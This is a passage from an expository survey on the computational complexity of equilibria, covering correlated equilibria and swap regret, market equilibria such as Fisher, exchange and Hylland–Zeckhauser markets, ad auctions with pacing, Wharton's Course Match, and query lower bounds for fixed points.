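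The dual has no solution, so the search for one must fail, which is why the method is called "ellipsoid against hope". After polynomially many steps, the averaged constraints it has generated contradict each other. By duality, a small linear program can then find weights that mix the corresponding product distributions into a correlated equilibrium. To sample from this equilibrium, we pick one of the product distributions with probability equal to its weight and draw each player's recommendation independently from it.

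The method works whenever we can compute expected payoffs quickly for players who randomize independently. This is easy in graphical and polymatrix games. In a congestion game, we can compute the probability that $k$ drivers use a road by adding the drivers one at a time. So for congestion games that list every player's options, we can find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, although finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete and finding a mixed one is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS.

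In *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (2010), Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar identified a flaw in the original analysis. The averaged constraints can have many more digits than the original ones, so the ellipsoid method may stop before they contradict each other. They also found a three-player game for which the algorithm can't return an exact equilibrium, because the only equilibrium of the form it produces has irrational probabilities. A small change to the algorithm still gives an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

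Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, repaired the exact version within weeks. They start with the same product distribution and fix the players' actions one at a time, each time choosing an action that does not reduce the expected violation. This produces a single combination of actions whose constraint is violated. The method therefore uses only the original constraints, which avoids the extra digits. The equilibrium is also simpler because it mixes only polynomially many combinations of actions.

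### Why the best one is harder to find

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that finding the *best* correlated equilibrium is NP-hard for many of the same games. If we add an objective such as the total payoff, the right sides of the dual constraints are no longer all equal. When all switching rates are zero, checking for a violated constraint now means deciding whether any combination of actions has a total payoff above a given number.

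Finding the best correlated equilibrium is hard even when people only choose between two rooms. Suppose all dislikes are mutual and each person earns 1 for every person they dislike who is in the other room. A split that separates the most pairs who dislike each other is a pure equilibrium, because anyone who gained by moving would separate even more. The best correlated equilibrium therefore has the same total payoff as this split. Computing that payoff is equivalent to solving the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

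Symmetric games, and graphical games whose network is close enough to a tree, are exceptions. For these, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden group the constraints into polynomially many classes and find an optimal correlated equilibrium in polynomial time.

### Regret and swap regret

Players can also reach a correlated equilibrium by learning. Suppose they play the same game every day. On day $t$, a player uses mixed strategy $p_t$ and then finds out what each action $i$ would have earned against the others' strategies, a number $r_t(i)$ between 0 and 1. After $T$ days, the player's (external) regret is

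$$\max_i \sum_{t} r_t(i) - \sum_t \sum_j p_t(j)\, r_t(j),$$

the most the player could have gained by playing one fixed action throughout. Swap regret allows a finer revision. It is the most the player could have gained with a rule $\varphi$ that replaces each action $j$ by $\varphi(j)$ whenever the player used it:

$$\max_\varphi \sum_t \sum_j p_t(j)\,\bigl[r_t(\varphi(j)) - r_t(j)\bigr].$$

If the players in Moulin and Vial's game cycle through the three diagonal cells, the row player averages 4 per day, more than any fixed row would have earned, and so has no external regret. But replacing Bottom with Top would have earned 4 instead of 2 every third day, so the swap regret is $2/3$ per day (before we rescale the payoffs).

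Low swap regret for everyone leads to an approximate correlated equilibrium. Suppose that after $T$ days no player has swap regret above $\varepsilon T$. Let a mediator pick one of the days at random, and then draw each player's recommendation from the strategy they used that day. A player who applies the rule $\varphi$ to these recommendations gains, on average,

$$\frac1T \sum_t \sum_j p_t(j)\,\bigl[r_t(\varphi(j)) - r_t(j)\bigr] \le \varepsilon.$$

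So the distribution is an $\varepsilon$-approximate correlated equilibrium. The recommendations are correlated because they all come from the same day, even though the players randomized independently on each day. If we allow only rules that replace every action with one fixed action, the same calculation shows that low external regret gives an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

The definition of an approximate correlated equilibrium must let players change all of their recommendations at once. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, note that if a player could change only one, then choosing among all $n$ actions uniformly at random would always be a $1/n$-approximate equilibrium.

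### Learning with few rounds

External regret is easy to keep low. The multiplicative weights algorithm plays action $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\eta R_i}$, where $R_i$ is the total payoff action $i$ would have earned so far and $\eta$ is a small constant. Its regret after $T$ days is at most $2\sqrt{T\log n}$. With 1,000 actions, the average regret per day is below 0.1 after about 2,800 days.

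Until 2023, the best algorithms for swap regret needed about $n\log n/\varepsilon^2$ days, or roughly 700,000 in the same example. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour had asked in 2007 whether this could be improved. Peng and Rubinstein gave an algorithm that needs

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$$

days. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, independently found nearly the same algorithm, with a bound of $(\log n)^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon)}$.

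Peng and Rubinstein run $K = 2/\varepsilon$ copies of multiplicative weights at different speeds and play the average of the copies' strategies. Copy $k$ updates its strategy every $H^{k-1}$ days and restarts every $H^k$ days, where $H = 16\log n/\varepsilon^2$.

To see why this works, let $B_k$ be the total payoff of a player who knew in advance the best action for each period of $H^k$ days. Copy $k$ keeps its strategy fixed for $H^{k-1}$ days at a time, so no swap rule could have raised its payoff above $B_{k-1}$. But it earns almost $B_k$, because it does nearly as well as the best fixed action between restarts. Its swap regret is therefore at most $B_{k-1} - B_k$ plus an error of $\varepsilon T/2$. Over all the copies, the differences sum to $B_0 - B_K$, which is at most $T$. Dividing by the number of copies leaves at most $\varepsilon T/2$, and adding the error gives a total of at most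 $\varepsilon T$.

For games of ordinary size, the new bound is much worse than the old one. With 1,000 actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Peng and Rubinstein's formula gives about $10^{81}$ days. It beats the old bound, $n\log n/\varepsilon^2$, only with more than about $10^{108}$ actions. But a player with 360 yes-or-no decisions has that many pure strategies, and the old bound was useless for such players.

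Both papers also proved that the dependence on $\varepsilon$ is mostly unavoidable. Dagan and colleagues showed that any algorithm needs either nearly $n/\varepsilon^2$ rounds or a number of rounds exponential in a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

### Why the same approach fails for Nash equilibria

A learning process is *uncoupled* if each player reacts only to past play and their own payoffs. Processes that minimize swap regret are uncoupled, and they lead to correlated equilibria in every game. But in 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied players who adjust their strategies smoothly, each in a direction that depends on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs. They proved that no such process always converges to a Nash equilibrium, even in games that have only one.

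This theorem doesn't cover players who experiment at random. They can keep trying new strategies until nobody wants to change, eventually reaching an approximate Nash equilibrium. We can show that any such process must be slow by counting how much the players have to tell each other. Suppose each player knows only their own payoffs, and they exchange messages until they find an equilibrium. The table gives the number of bits they need, according to Peng and Rubinstein's survey of earlier work and their own result.

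| Game | Correlated equilibrium | Nash equilibrium, for some constant error |
|---|---|---|
| $m$ players, two actions each | Polynomial in $m$, even if exact | At least $2^{cm}$ for some $c > 0$ |
| Two players, $n$ actions each | $(\log n)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ for error $\varepsilon$ | At least $n^{2-o(1)}$ |

Babichenko and Rubinstein proved the lower bound for many players in 2017, and Mika Göös and Rubinstein proved it for two players a year later. Each of the two players has a table of $n^2$ payoffs, and the two-player bound implies that they can do little better than send the whole table.

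In a game where each player has two actions, watching a player reveals one bit per day. If $m$ players learn about each other only in this way, they need at least $2^{cm}/m$ days to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. This bound does not depend on their computing power, so it would hold even if every problem in PPAD had a fast algorithm. It does not apply to a central planner who knows all the payoffs.

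### Stochastic games

In a stochastic game, the players' actions also affect which game they play next. A stationary strategy depends only on the current state, not on the time or earlier play. In 2023 Daskalakis, Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even with two players and a constant error. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* mentions that a version of this result relied on PCP-for-PPAD, an assumption that has since been proved.

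The problem remains hard when only one player acts in each state. The players then never move at the same time, and stationary strategies can't carry a signal from one state to the next, so there is nothing to correlate. A stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of such a game is therefore a stationary Nash equilibrium.

The problem does not arise if strategies may depend on the time. If the players discount the future, we can ignore everything after some distant round and work backwards from there, solving a linear program for each state and round.

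### Extensive-form games

Players in extensive-form games can have exponentially many pure strategies, so the linear program for correlated equilibrium can have exponentially many constraints as well as variables. The ellipsoid against hope algorithm therefore doesn't apply directly.

One response is to change when players receive their recommendations. In the extensive-form correlated equilibrium, which von Stengel and Forges proposed in 2008, the mediator chooses complete strategies before the game starts but reveals each recommended move only when the player has to make it.

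The timing can matter a lot, as an example of Roger Myerson's shows. Player 1 first chooses between Out, which ends the game and pays both players 3, and In. After In, both choose simultaneously:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If player 1 hears the whole plan at the start, the mediator cannot recommend In followed by Top, because that earns player 1 at most 2, while Out earns 3. Player 2 therefore expects at most 3. If the mediator waits until player 1 has chosen In before recommending the next move, it can toss a coin between (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left), and each player then expects 4.5.

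Wan Huang and von Stengel adapted the "ellipsoid against hope" algorithm to extensive-form correlated equilibrium in 2008. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (2024) extends the method to a stronger requirement, under which players can't gain by applying any linear map to their recommended strategies. The extended method also finds exact equilibria in polynomial time.

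The 2023 algorithms were the first real progress on Aumann's original concept. Multiplicative weights can run efficiently on a game tree without listing all the strategies, and the number of rounds depends on the number of strategies only through its logarithm. We can therefore find an $\varepsilon$-approximate correlated equilibrium of an extensive-form game in polynomial time for any constant $\varepsilon$. But the exponent of the polynomial grows like $1/\varepsilon$, so computing an equilibrium with an error of 1% is already impractical.

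### Fixed sets

Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, showed that correlated equilibria can be as hard to find as Nash equilibria when the players have very large strategy sets. Their proof generalizes fixed points to *fixed sets*. A fixed set of a map $f$ is a finite set of points, each of which is a weighted average of the images of points in the set. A fixed set with one point is a fixed point, and a cycle of $f$ is also a fixed set.

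Fixed sets come from an imitation game in which two players choose points $x$ and $y$ in a $d$-dimensional cube. Player 1 loses the squared distance between $x$ and $y$, and player 2 loses the squared distance between $y$ and $f(x)$. The mean minimizes expected squared distance, so in a correlated equilibrium each recommended $x$ is an average of possible values of $y$, and each recommended $y$ is an average of possible values of $f(x)$. Every recommended $x$ is therefore an average of images under $f$ of recommended values of $x$, so these values form a fixed set.

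It remains to show that fixed sets are hard to find. For cycles, we can slow the map down by replacing $f$ with

$$f_\alpha(x) = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha f(x)$$

for a tiny $\alpha$. Each step then covers a distance of at most about $\alpha$, so the points of a cycle of length $k$ all lie within about $k\alpha$ of each other. The displacements $f(x) - x$ must add up to zero around the cycle. Since they are nearly equal at such close points, each of them is nearly zero, and every point of the cycle is an approximate fixed point of $f$.

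In a general fixed set, a point can be an average of images that are far apart, so slowing the map down once isn't enough. Anagnostides and colleagues run several copies of $f$ side by side, each slowed down by a different amount. The same averaging weights have to work for every copy, so one of the copies must contain an approximate fixed point of $f$.

The resulting theorem is that for every $C$ there is a $c > 0$ such that it is PPAD-hard to find a $d^{-c}$-approximate correlated equilibrium that uses at most $d^C$ combinations of strategies. Some limit on the number of combinations is necessary for this proof, because if we apply $f$ about $1/\varepsilon$ times and keep all the points we visit, we get an $\varepsilon$-approximate fixed set. Unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm, the theorem rules out a counterpart of ellipsoid against hope for these games that runs in time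 polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. An algorithm whose output length grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$ is still possible.

The result extends to polytope games with a constant number of players, where payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy. For polynomially small errors, the extension uses PCP-for-PPAD. Since every mixture of Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, finding any such mixture is just as hard under the same limits.

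Extensive-form games are a special case of polytope games, and the hardness proof doesn't apply to them. Anagnostides and colleagues did prove that, in these games, a player needs a number of rounds exponential in the dimension $d$ of the strategy set to bring average swap regret down to some polynomially small level, even with unlimited computing power and an opponent who ignores what the player does. An algorithm that is given the whole game might still be fast, but in November 2026 nobody knew whether one could find correlated equilibria of extensive-form games to high precision in polynomial time.

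## Market and auction equilibria, 1959 to 2026

In a large market, people affect one another only through prices. A competitive equilibrium consists of a price for every good and a bundle of goods for every buyer, such that

- no buyer can afford a bundle they like better, and
- the bundles use up the supply of every good that isn't free.

Finding a buyer's best bundle at given prices is usually easy. The difficulty is finding prices at which everyone's best bundles add up to the supply. A convex program finds such prices for some kinds of buyers, but for others the problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

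### The Eisenberg–Gale program

In a Fisher market, named after the economist Irving Fisher, each buyer $i$ has a budget $e_i$ and no use for leftover money. There is one divisible unit of each good. We start with linear utilities, where buyer $i$ gets utility $u_{ij}$ from each unit of good $j$, whatever else they buy.

In 1959, in a paper about betting pools, Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed that an equilibrium solves an optimization problem. If $x_{ij}$ is the amount of good $j$ that buyer $i$ gets, the problem is

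$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize } \ & \textstyle\sum_i e_i \log U_i, \quad \text{where } U_i = \sum_j u_{ij}x_{ij},\\
\text{subject to } \ & \textstyle\sum_i x_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{ for every good } j, \quad x_{ij} \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The prices come out of the solution. Let $p_j$ be the rate at which the maximum would grow if there were slightly more of good $j$. Giving the extra amount to buyer $i$ raises the sum at the rate $e_iu_{ij}/U_i$, so

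$$\frac{e_i u_{ij}}{U_i} \le p_j, \quad \text{with equality if } x_{ij} > 0.$$

It follows that $u_{ij}/p_j$ is at most $U_i/e_i$ for every good, and equal to it for the goods that buyer $i$ gets. Each buyer therefore gets only goods that offer the most utility per unit of money. Multiplying the equality by $x_{ij}$ and summing over all goods gives $\sum_j p_jx_{ij} = e_i$, so each buyer spends exactly their budget.

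Suppose two buyers want wine and bread.

| | Budget | Utility per unit of wine | Utility per unit of bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyer 1** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Buyer 2** | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose buyer 1 gets an amount $a$ of wine and no bread. The sum is $3\log(2a) + 7\log(5-3a)$, which is largest when $3/a = 21/(5-3a)$, so $a = 1/2$. This gives $U_1 = 1$ and $U_2 = 7/2$. Wine costs $3 \cdot 2/1 = 6$ and bread costs $7 \cdot 2/(7/2) = 4$. Buyer 1 gets $1/3$ of a unit of utility per unit of money from wine and only $1/4$ from bread, so the assumption was right. Buyer 2 gets $1/2$ from either, and spends 3 on the other half of the wine and 4 on the bread.

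The sum is concave, so every local maximum is global, and general methods approximate the maximum in polynomial time. Nikhil Devanur, Papadimitriou, Amin Saberi and Vijay Vazirani published an exact polynomial-time algorithm for linear utilities in 2008, and James Orlin found a strongly polynomial one in 2010. Eisenberg had extended the program in 1961 to every concave utility function for which doubling a bundle doubles its utility.

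### Exchange markets

In an exchange market, traders bring goods instead of money, and each trader's budget is what those goods are worth at the market prices. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that such a market has an equilibrium under mild conditions, mainly that traders never consider a mixture of two bundles worse than both of them. Their proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a generalization of Brouwer's, and gives no efficient way to find the equilibrium prices.

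A Fisher market is a special case in which each trader owns the same share of every good. In the example, buyer 1 would own 30% of the wine and 30% of the bread. In the general case, a price change makes some traders richer and others poorer, so we can't use budgets as fixed weights in the Eisenberg–Gale program.

Linear utilities are still tractable. Suppose trader $i$ brings one unit of good $i$. E. Nenakov and M. Primak looked for positive prices and an allocation with $\sum_i x_{ij} \le 1$ for every good and

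$$\sum_k u_{ik}x_{ik} \ \ge\ u_{ij}\,\frac{p_i}{p_j} \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

The right side is what trader $i$ would get by selling good $i$ and spending all the money on good $j$. Each trader's bundle is therefore at least as good as the best one they can afford, so it must cost at least $p_i$. But the bundles together cost no more than all the goods, and the total price of the goods is the traders' total income. Each bundle therefore costs exactly its owner's income, and we have an equilibrium.

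If we write each price as $p_i = e^{\pi_i}$, the right side becomes the convex function $u_{ij}e^{\pi_i - \pi_j}$, so the solutions form a convex set. Kamal Jain found the same program independently and used it in 2004 to compute exact equilibria in polynomial time. In 2019 Jugal Garg and László Végh gave a strongly polynomial algorithm.

Other exchange markets are tractable if their goods are weak gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one good never reduces the demand for another. Bruno Codenotti, Benton McCune and Kasturi Varadarajan proved that in such markets, a process that raises the prices of goods in excess demand and lowers the others converges quickly to an approximate equilibrium.

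### Goods that people use together

A buyer with a Leontief utility function wants goods in fixed proportions, such as two slices of bread for every slice of cheese. If bread becomes more expensive, this buyer buys less of both, so the goods are not substitutes. In *Leontief Economies Encode Nonzero Sum Two-Player Games*, Codenotti, Saberi and colleagues showed how to turn any two-player game into an exchange market whose traders have Leontief utility functions.

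Their market has one trader for each action in the game, and each trader brings one unit of their own good. Each player's traders want only the other player's goods, in proportions that come from the payoffs. For the game of the two friends, with 1 added to every payoff, the traders are as follows.

| Trader | Wants |
|---|---|
| **Top** | The goods of Left and Right in the proportion 2 : 1 |
| **Bottom** | The goods of Left and Right in the proportion 1 : 3 |
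| **Left** | The goods of Top and Bottom in the proportion 3 : 1 |
| **Right** | The goods of Top and Bottom in the proportion 1 : 2 |

This market has three equilibria, one for each equilibrium of the game. The prices, in the order of the table and up to scaling, are $(1,0,1,0)$, $(0,1,0,1)$ and $(4,3,3,4)$. In the first, the goods of Bottom and Right are free, so those two traders have no income and can't buy what they want. This corresponds to the pure equilibrium of Top and Left. In the third, the traders' utilities are $2/5$, $1/5$, $1/5$ and $2/5$. Rescaling each pair to sum to one gives the mixed equilibrium, $(2/3, 1/3)$ and $(1/3, 2/3)$.

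Halfway between the first two equilibria, all prices are equal. Left would then demand $3/4$ of a unit of Top's good and Right would demand $1/3$, which together exceed the one unit available. The equilibria therefore don't form a convex set. Codenotti and colleagues observed that the equilibria did form a convex set in every market for which a polynomial-time algorithm was known.

Chen and Deng's theorem about two-player games then implied that finding an equilibrium in these markets is PPAD-hard. Huang and Teng extended this to approximate equilibria with polynomially small errors in *On the Approximation and Smoothed Complexity of Leontief Market Equilibria*. *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Markets under Leontief and PLC Utilities* (2014) uses a reduction from three-player games to show that computing exact equilibria in general Leontief exchange markets is FIXP-hard. Some Leontief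 markets have no equilibrium at all, and Codenotti and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given market has one is NP-hard.

However, this hardness also depends on where the budgets come from. In a Fisher market, where budgets are fixed, Eisenberg's version of the program still works for Leontief buyers, because doubling a buyer's bundle doubles their utility.

### Buyers who have had enough

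Utilities can also be separable, meaning that a buyer's utility is a sum with one term for each good. If each term is linear, the goods are substitutes, which is the easy case. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2009) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* that finding an equilibrium of an exchange market becomes PPAD-complete once each term may have two linear pieces, the second less steep than the first.

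The extra piece lets a rise in one price lower another. Suppose a buyer with a budget of 1 badly wants half a unit of tea and has no use for more. Whatever money is left goes on sugar, and nobody else buys sugar. If tea costs $p$, the buyer spends $p/2$ on it, so one unit of sugar must cost

$$1 - \frac p2.$$

This buyer works like a subtraction gate. With other buyers for the other gates, prices can imitate a generalized circuit, including its cycles.

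Chen and colleagues instead encode a two-player game directly. They start with traders whose linear utilities keep every price between 1 and 2. For example, if everyone values each good at most twice as much as any other, a good that costs more than twice as much as another has no buyers. The amount by which a price exceeds 1, once rescaled, represents the probability of an action. They then add traders who own too little to upset these limits, but whose purchases force the probabilities to form an approximate equilibrium of the game. The limits matter because with them we can work out which goods each new trader will buy first without knowing the prices.

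Vazirani and Yannakakis proved the same result for Fisher markets, as did Chen and Teng in *Spending is not Easier than Trading* (2009). Fixed budgets don't make equilibria easier to compute here because the last step of Eisenberg and Gale's argument fails. When utility levels off, the marginal utility of a good times the amount bought is less than the utility that amount provides, so buyers would have money left over at the program's prices.

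### Buyers who accept slightly less

Most of these hardness results allow supply and demand to differ a little but require every buyer to get the best bundle they can afford. In practice, buyers may accept a bundle that is nearly as good. A bundle is $(1-\delta)$-optimal if it gives at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the highest utility the buyer can afford. Garg and colleagues showed in 2026 that an allocation maximizing the product of the buyers' utilities, with suitable prices, gives every buyer a $1/2$-optimal bundle. Convex optimization finds such an allocation for separable piecewise-linear utilities and many others.

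*Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles*, from April 2026, shows that some smaller constant $\delta > 0$ makes the problem PPAD-hard if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds. This is true even if

- all buyers have the same budget,
- the utility of each good is linear up to a cap, and
- demand for each good may differ from supply by any constant below $1/9$ of a unit.

Since OpenAI's theorem proves the conjecture, this result is now unconditional.

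The proof needs the conjecture because buyers whose bundles are only approximately optimal can break some of the gates. With $\delta = 0.1$, for example, a buyer with linear utilities can waste a tenth of their budget and still have a 0.9-optimal bundle, so together the buyers can spend a tenth of all the money on anything. Earlier constructions included one buyer far richer than all the others, and a small part of that buyer's budget could break every gate. The new construction has no such buyer, so the misspent money can break only a small constant fraction of the gates. If buyers are not allowed to spend money on goods that are useless to them, the problem is hard for a constant $\delta$ even without the conjecture.

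The paper also proves a converse for markets in which each buyer wants only a few goods, each good has only a few interested buyers, and the budgets and slopes lie within fixed ranges. These include the markets in the hardness proof. If the problem is PPAD-hard for some constant $\delta$ in such markets, then the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true, so an unconditional proof of hardness for them would also prove the conjecture.

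### Assigning people to places

Suppose $n$ students must divide $n$ rooms among themselves, one each, without paying. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed giving each student one unit of artificial money to buy probabilities of getting the rooms. The probabilities must add up to one for each student and for each room, so that a lottery can assign the rooms with these probabilities. No student would prefer another's probabilities, because everyone had the same budget and could have bought them.

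For example, three students value three rooms as follows.

| | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Students 1 and 2** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Student 3** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Price** | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At these prices, students 1 and 2 each buy half of room A and take half of room C, and student 3 buys all of room B. All three do better than they would with an equal chance of each room, which would give students 1 and 2 a utility of $1/3$ and student 3 about 0.63.

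The requirement that probabilities sum to one makes a cheap room and an expensive one complements, even though utilities are linear and budgets are fixed, as in the easy case of a Fisher market. A student who can't afford a whole unit of the expensive room has to fill up with the cheap one. If the cheap room costs $q < 1$ and the expensive one costs $p > 1$, a student who mixes them gets $(1-q)/(p-q)$ of the expensive room. This share falls as $q$ rises, so a higher price for the cheap room reduces demand for the expensive one.

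Vazirani and Yannakakis gave a strongly polynomial algorithm for the case where each student has only two different values. Chen and coauthors proved in 2021 that the problem is PPAD-hard with four values. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models*, from October 2026, settled the case of three. It proved that for every fixed fraction $a$ between 0 and 1, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that finding an equilibrium with error $c/n$ is PPAD-complete, even if all students use only the values 0, $a$ and 1. The error limits both how far students may overspend and how much utility they may lose.

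The proof uses students who value a cheap room at $a$ and an expensive one at 1. With $a = 1/2$, suppose the expensive room costs 3.8 and the cheap one 0.95. The cheap room offers more utility per unit of money and the expensive one more utility per unit of probability, so the student buys some probability of each and spends about 0.067 on the expensive room. If the cheap room's price falls to 0.90, that spending nearly doubles, to about 0.131. Through such students, one room's price can affect another's, which is enough to build a game in which each player must respond to the sum of a few other players' strategies.

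In June 2026, Braverman, Liu and colleagues proved in *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* that, assuming the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, computing these equilibria is PPAD-hard for some constant error. The October paper proves the same with only the values 0, $a$ and 1. Both results are now unconditional. As in Fisher markets, Braverman and colleagues didn't need the conjecture for the case where students may not spend money on rooms they value at zero.

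Liu, Tao and Yan (2026), in *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria*, proved that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm for any error above 0.0755211, improving on the best earlier guarantee of $1/e \approx 0.368$.

| Students' values | Error | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Two per student | None | Strongly polynomial |
| 0, $a$ and 1 | $c/n$ | PPAD-complete |
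| 0, $a$ and 1 | Some small constant | PPAD-hard |
| Any between 0 and 1 | Just above 0.0755 | Polynomial |
| Any between 0 and 1 | None | FIXP-complete |

### Auctions

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so bidders have to guess how far below their value they can bid and still win. In one model where bidders know only their own values, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete and finding an exact one is FIXP-complete, as Shimizu recounts. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest competing bid. For a single item, bidding one's true value is optimal whatever the others do, so finding an equilibrium requires no computation.

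Adding budgets makes the problem hard again. Online advertisers take part in many auctions at once, and software often controls their spending by *pacing*, which multiplies all of an advertiser's bids by the same number between 0 and 1. In a pacing equilibrium, no advertiser exceeds their budget, and any advertiser with money left has a multiplier of 1.

Suppose two advertisers each have a budget of 3, and each values its favourite advertising slot at 10 and the other's favourite at 6. With first-price auctions, both scale their values by a multiplier of 0.3, so each wins its favourite slot with a bid of 3 against 1.8. With second-price auctions, both use a multiplier of $1/2$, so each bids 5 for its favourite slot and pays the other's bid of 3. As long as the winners stay the same, an advertiser's payment depends only on its own multiplier in the first-price case and only on the other's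 in the second-price case.

With first-price auctions, the equilibrium multipliers are unique, and a version of the Eisenberg–Gale program finds them in polynomial time. Xi Chen, Christian Kroer and Rachitesh Kumar proved that finding even one pacing equilibrium is PPAD-complete for second-price auctions. Conitzer, Kroer, Eric Sodomka and Nicolas Stier-Moses had already proved that finding the one with the highest revenue is NP-hard.

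Second-price pacing with budgets always has a rational equilibrium, but the three models that Shimizu proved FIXP-complete in November 2026 may have only irrational equilibria. The first is pacing for advertisers who require a minimum return on what they spend, and the second is an auction for positions in shopping results. The third is *throttling*, in which each advertiser keeps its bids fixed but takes part only with some probability, which is the same for all items.

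An example from throttling shows where the function $1/(1+x)$ in Shimizu's proof comes from. Suppose an advertiser with a budget of 2 takes part with probability $y$ and is the highest bidder for two items. A rival who always takes part bids 2 for the first item. Another rival, who takes part with probability $x$, bids 2 for the second, which is free if that rival is absent. The advertiser's expected payment is $2y + 2xy$, and setting it equal to the budget gives $y = 1/(1+x)$.

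### Course allocation

Business schools face a version of the room problem in which each student needs a whole schedule of courses. Lotteries over single seats don't work well, since a student may want two courses only together, or want two that clash. With indivisible seats and equal budgets, there may be no equilibrium. If two students want the last seat in a course, either both can afford it or neither can. But if one has a budget of 1 and the other 1.01, then at a price of 1.005 only the second can afford it.

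Eric Budish built this idea into approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes in 2011. Students get slightly different budgets of artificial money, and a few courses may end up with slightly too many or too few students. If there are $M$ courses and each student takes at most $k$, with $2k \le M$, Budish proved that there are always budgets and prices for which the total error is at most

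$$\frac{\sqrt{2kM}}{2},$$

however small the differences between budgets have to be. We compute the total error by squaring each course's error, adding the squares and taking the square root. For 350 courses and five per student the bound is about 30, which allows a typical error of 1.6 seats per course. It does not grow with the number of students.

Budish's proof uses a fixed-point theorem. Abraham Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proved that finding an allocation that meets Budish's guarantee is PPAD-complete for some fixed limit on the budget differences. Braverman and colleagues note that this result never depended on PCP-for-PPAD.

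The Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania has nevertheless used the method since 2013. Budish, Gérard Cachon, Judd Kessler and Othman described the system, Course Match, in 2017. Each semester it assigned about 1,700 students to up to 350 courses. It searches for prices by trial and error on many computers at once, and solves billions of small optimization problems to find the students' best schedules at the prices it tries. In 2023 Budish, Othman, Rubinstein and two coauthors published a search method that is several orders of magnitude faster. On real course data, a version of it found prices with no clearing error.

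## Evidence that PPAD has no fast algorithm, 1989 to 2026

PPAD-complete problems are intractable only if End-of-Line has no fast algorithm. Nobody has proved that it has none, even assuming P ≠ NP, and Megiddo's argument makes the usual approach of proving NP-hardness very unlikely to work. The evidence so far is therefore indirect. It includes lower bounds for algorithms that treat the input as a black box, and results showing that a fast algorithm would break cryptography.

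### Finding a fixed point from values alone

Suppose we want an approximate fixed point of a continuous map $f$ from a cube to itself. We can query $f$ at any point, but we can't see how $f$ is computed. We count only the number of queries.

In one dimension, few queries are enough to locate a fixed point. The difference $f(x) - x$ is at least 0 at the left end of the interval and at most 0 at the right end, so we can query the midpoint and keep a half in which the sign changes. Twenty queries narrow the interval to a millionth of its length.

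No comparable method works in higher dimensions. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis (1989), in *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points*, proved that any method that only evaluates the function can need a number of evaluations exponential in both the digits of accuracy and the number of variables. Chen and Deng, in *Matching Algorithmic Bounds for Finding a Brouwer Fixed Point*, studied a version on a grid with $n$ points along each side and showed that the exact growth rate of the number of evaluations needed is $n^{d-1}$ for any fixed dimension $d \ge 2$.

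Their algorithm cuts the grid in two with a wall and queries every point on the wall. A parity count, similar to the one in Sperner's lemma, then identifies a half that contains a fixed point. A three-dimensional grid with 1,000 points per side takes at most seven million queries, compared with a billion for exhaustive search. But each additional digit of accuracy multiplies the number of queries by a hundred.

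Hirsch and colleagues prove the 1989 lower bound by hiding a path. They divide the cube into small cubes, run a tube through some of them, and define a function whose only fixed point is at the tube's far end. Away from the tube, the function doesn't depend on the tube's route, so a query there reveals only that the tube doesn't pass through that point.

End-of-Line is hard if we replace its circuits with a black box that returns the successor and predecessor of any string. An opponent can make up the box's answers as we go along. If we ask about the last known string on the line from $0^n$, the opponent names a successor that has not come up before. If we ask about a string that has not come up, the opponent declares it isolated. Each question uses up at most one new string and the answers never conflict, so we can't find an end until we have asked about nearly all $2^n$ strings.

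This opponent can't predict a randomized algorithm's choices, so bounds for these algorithms use a path drawn at random in advance. *Paths Beyond Local Search* gives a nearly tight bound of this kind for grids. Babichenko (2013), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved one for games with $n$ players and two actions each, when the algorithm can query only the payoffs for chosen combinations of actions. For some constant error, a randomized algorithm needs $2^{cn}$ queries to find an approximate equilibrium in the strict sense. The proof gives $c = 1/22170$, so the bound is only two queries for a game with 22,170 players.

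### Oracle separations, and algorithms that read the circuit

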